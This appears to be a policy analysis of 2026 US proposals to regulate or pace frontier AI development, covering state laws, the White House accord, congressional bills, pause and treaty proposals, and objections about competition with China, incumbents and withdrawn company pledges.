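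Illinois has enacted its own law, SB 315. The sponsors of the Illinois, New York and California laws seem to think such laws are not enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, they urge developers to agree immediately on a shared pace of development that outsiders can verify. They think coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and they expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

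The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main attempts to override these laws has been a statute.

### The White House accord

Trump has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that invited developers to share their most advanced models with the government. He had cancelled an earlier signing event because, as Newsday quotes him, he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the rules for reviewing these models are confidential.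 Without access to those rules, nobody outside the government can check whether it treats all developers alike.

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of its wording. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

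The promise to monitor models during training is useful, because the developers' recent accidents happened before release. But the accord does not provide a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in its own right. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, which is led by the director of national intelligence and includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). A body made up of the president's own appointees would be poorly placed to check the government's own use of AI.

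### Proposals to slow or stop development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they want the government to help build the means to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the letter's request for American support for an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools". Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. This may be partly because even someone who opposes any slowdown today could sign such a request.

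Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers and cooperation between governments. By Gan's summary, it argues that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could add a year or two for safety research and testing. In his second essay, Amodei added capability thresholds for blocking individual models.

The AI Futures Project offers a more detailed plan. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four measures, all of which assume that the federal government enforces them:

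1. A temporary pause. Companies stop improving their most capable models, for example because they must use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power. Companies might have to use 70 per cent to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results they publish. Publishing the work discourages a company from passing off other research as safety research, because its competitors would benefit too.
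3. A delay on using new models for research. Companies may use an AI system to help develop AI only if its training ended, say, nine months earlier.
4. A limit on risk. The government enforces a monthly cap on each company's existential risk, using outside assessors' estimates.

The project would use the pause as a stopgap, adopt either the second or the third measure, and move to the risk limit when assessors were ready. It wants aggressive pacing to start by the time companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for this range from 2027 to 2030.

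The AI Futures Project's risk limit of 1 per cent a month is far more permissive than American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the project's example, the limit would reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. Jonas would have rejected such a gamble outright. The project argues that the United States may be unable to get the risk much lower by itself without falling behind China.

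In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would go much further. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems. The researchers admit that the treaty would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and America's lead in the field. They also admit that it would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think this risk would be smaller than it is now.

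The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development if that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the bill, and Obernolte has not yet accepted the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can still veto their bills.

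The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to review it. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to break into secured systems without permission, and if that ability alone were enough, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would already count as superintelligent.

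| Instrument | Whom it aims to protect | What triggers action | Who decides | Can it stop development? | Review, appeal or end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | People and society in the EU | Training above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | European Commission | It can remove a model from the market, but generally cannot stop training | EU courts; no end date |
| California's SB 53 (law) | People exposed to a catastrophic incident | Training above 10^26 operations | Attorney general and courts | No | Courts decide penalties; no end date |
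| New York's RAISE Act (law from 2027) | Much the same | Much the same | State officials and courts | No | Courts decide penalties; no end date |
| California's SB 813 (bill, as introduced) | People who could sue for injury or damage | A developer seeks a certificate | Private certifiers approved by the state | No | The state can withdraw a certifier's approval |
| White House accord (voluntary) | "The American people and the world" | Training or deploying frontier models | The companies | No | Companies can leave at any time |
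| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The public | For an emergency order, an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Yes | Courts, under general administrative law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | The public | Training above 10^25 operations | Congress, then a new federal agency | Yes | Pause ends once the agency can review models; ban lasts until repealed |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (letter) | Everyone who could gain or lose from AI | Automation of AI research | The US and other governments | Only if governments later use the tools | None specified |
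| Amodei's essays (proposal) | Society at large | High capability without matching safety | Evaluators, companies and governments | Yes | No fixed length |
| AI Futures Project (proposal) | Humanity, from existential risk | AI nearly ready to replace human programmers | Federal government, advised by auditors | Yes | Limits change with new measurements |
| Draft treaty (proposal) | Humanity, from extinction and other catastrophes | Training runs above a set size, or forbidden research | Member states | Yes | Lasts until superintelligence could be built safely |

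### Public safety and humanity's future

These laws and proposals appeal mainly to public safety, catastrophe or existential risk, not to duties to people not yet born. The White House accord mentions a "safe future for everyone", which could easily mean everyone alive today. The preamble to the EU's AI Act says that AI should benefit all human beings and mentions its long-term effects on society and democracy, but such passages do not create duties.

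People who argue from concern for humanity's future tend to ask for stronger powers. Existing laws address present-day deaths, damage and rights, and rely mostly on disclosure and testing. The AI Futures Project and the treaty's drafters are concerned with extinction or permanent loss of control, and they want to limit development itself. But the FRONTIER Act would let an official halt development to prevent an imminent catastrophe, a power that can be justified without appealing to later generations. The open letter refers to a "dramatically better future" but asks for much less.

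People's estimates of the danger probably explain this pattern better than their views about future generations. Someone who expects a 75 per cent chance of an AI takeover within a few years has ample reason to want a halt just to protect people already alive. A legislator who cares deeply about the people of 2200 may still be content with an annual report if she thinks the danger is remote.

### An emergency order or an early hold

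The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the six-month hold, but its emergency order would come much later. A test result can trigger the hold, whereas the secretary of commerce could issue the order only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect developers from speculative orders, but it would also make the power less precautionary, because an order to stop may be too late once a catastrophe is imminent.

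The secretary is a political appointee whom the president can dismiss. The secretary would also have more room for favouritism than under a trigger based on measurement, because "imminent catastrophic risk" is a matter of judgement.

ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would control such orders better. The government would set binding standards and approve outside examiners, and it could issue emergency orders only as a last resort, subject to prompt court review. Eventually it would also assign the examiners, so that developers could not choose friendly ones. But much of the evidence would stay confidential, and the government would publish only a combined report each year, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a particular order was justified.

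### Rules that officials can check

A regulator enforcing a complete pause only needs to verify that no computing power is being used to train or improve models. Gan points out that a regulator enforcing a limit on catastrophic risk has to know the risk itself. The risk limit is better targeted, because it rewards companies for making their models safer and does not slow down harmless work, but it depends on estimates that nobody can verify.

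The AI Futures Project acknowledges that officials could abuse risk assessments. If an assessor exaggerates the risk from a company the government dislikes, nobody can prove that her judgement was biased. Companies would also press assessors to call their models safe. A rule about computing power, by contrast, applies to every frontier company in the same way, and an inspector who takes a bribe to ignore a violation leaves a fairly clear trail. A government that takes the limits on its own power seriously therefore has good reason to prefer this rule, even though it is cruder and will sometimes hold back safe models.

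IFP, an American think tank, proposes that officials specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move people and computing power from that research to new applications or safer methods. This would restrict research much less than a general halt, but it would still require accurate measurement of whether a company had crossed a threshold.

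It may also be possible to reduce the risk without slowing AI at all. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a rule that takes computing power from customers instead of from research on more capable models. In the model, more capable models arrive on schedule, and customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of AI services during the period. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 51 per cent, or from 25 per cent to 14 per cent if the risk is lower to begin with. These results rest on untested assumptions about safety research. Still, a regulator who had to use the least restrictive means would need to explain why this rule would not be enough before she ordered a hold, which she could do with little difficulty if the remaining risk were 51 per cent.

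### Bans that wait for permission to end

The six-month hold ends unless someone acts to continue it. The draft treaty's restrictions, by contrast, would last until superintelligence could be built safely. A 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute similarly calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures for the statement.

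This makes sense for someone who thinks a single mistake would be fatal, but scientists may never agree, and officials whose jobs depended on the ban would have little reason to say the conditions had been met. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a government that disliked AI could prolong the pause by taking years to set up the agency. A deadline for setting it up, with a vote in Congress if the deadline was missed, would prevent that.

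Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a draft Obernolte and Trahan circulated in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The expiry date applied to that override, not to a power over developers. Once it passed, states could have acted again if the federal rules had proved too weak.

### If rivals abroad keep going

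The usual objection to a slowdown is that competitors will not join it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be safer if they slowed down together. A US law can solve this problem among American companies by binding them all at once, but it cannot bind a company in China.

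The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It argues that if Americans stopped producing better models, China would need longer, about a year, to catch up, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the output of American models and copying American methods. The United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead. American companies are also badly protected against theft by foreign governments, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

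By these figures, a government could impose one six-month hold and keep its lead, but a series of holds would erase it. The one-year estimate is the project's own, though, and a government that relied on it might not discover an error until it had lost its lead.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) questions whether a country should give up safety rules to protect its lead in AI. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules for speed gains an advantage that soon disappears. If every country does this, all of them end up with dangerous systems and no safeguards. Abiri is persuasive about rules that cause little delay. But if rivals are so close behind, even a short halt could put them in front, and he would need to show that this would be harmless too.

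Other countries are also poorly prepared to oversee AI. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If an American halt drove development abroad, that work could easily end up under weaker supervision. This objection is much weaker against reporting rules and audits, which hardly slow a developer down.

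### If large companies benefit

Regulation can protect established companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors that new competitors cannot. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for transparency and independent oversight, and a sceptic might suspect that the company favours rules it already knows how to follow.

The state laws largely avoid this problem by putting most of the burden on very large developers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut and wants one national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI.

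The objection is stronger against powers to slow or stop AI development. If Congress banned training above 10^25 operations, companies that already had powerful models might keep selling them, but newcomers could not train models to compete. The AI Futures Project's requirement to use 70 per cent of computing power for customers would be easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users and nearly impossible for a laboratory that had not launched a product. An exemption for developers well behind the frontier would help, as long as it ended before their models became dangerous.

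### If companies withdraw their promises

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company still showed some restraint by delaying its next model in November. But a promise with this exception gives the least protection when competitors are close, which is when companies are most tempted to take risks.

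Bores and colleagues want a pact that would let outsiders verify whether developers were keeping their commitments. This would expose cheating but would not stop a company from openly leaving the pact.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards have more legal force than people assume. American courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would do, even if most of the industry does less. In 1932 a court found the owner of a tugboat at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although few tugs had one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A judge might similarly find a developer negligent for skipping the outside audits that six leading companies had called "critical".

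Such a case could begin only after someone had been hurt. The companies also wrote much of the standard, and a developer that hired an undemanding auditor could still say it had kept its promise. The accord itself says it may make sense to turn its measures into law. A law could require the audits before any harm occurred and let a public body choose the auditor.
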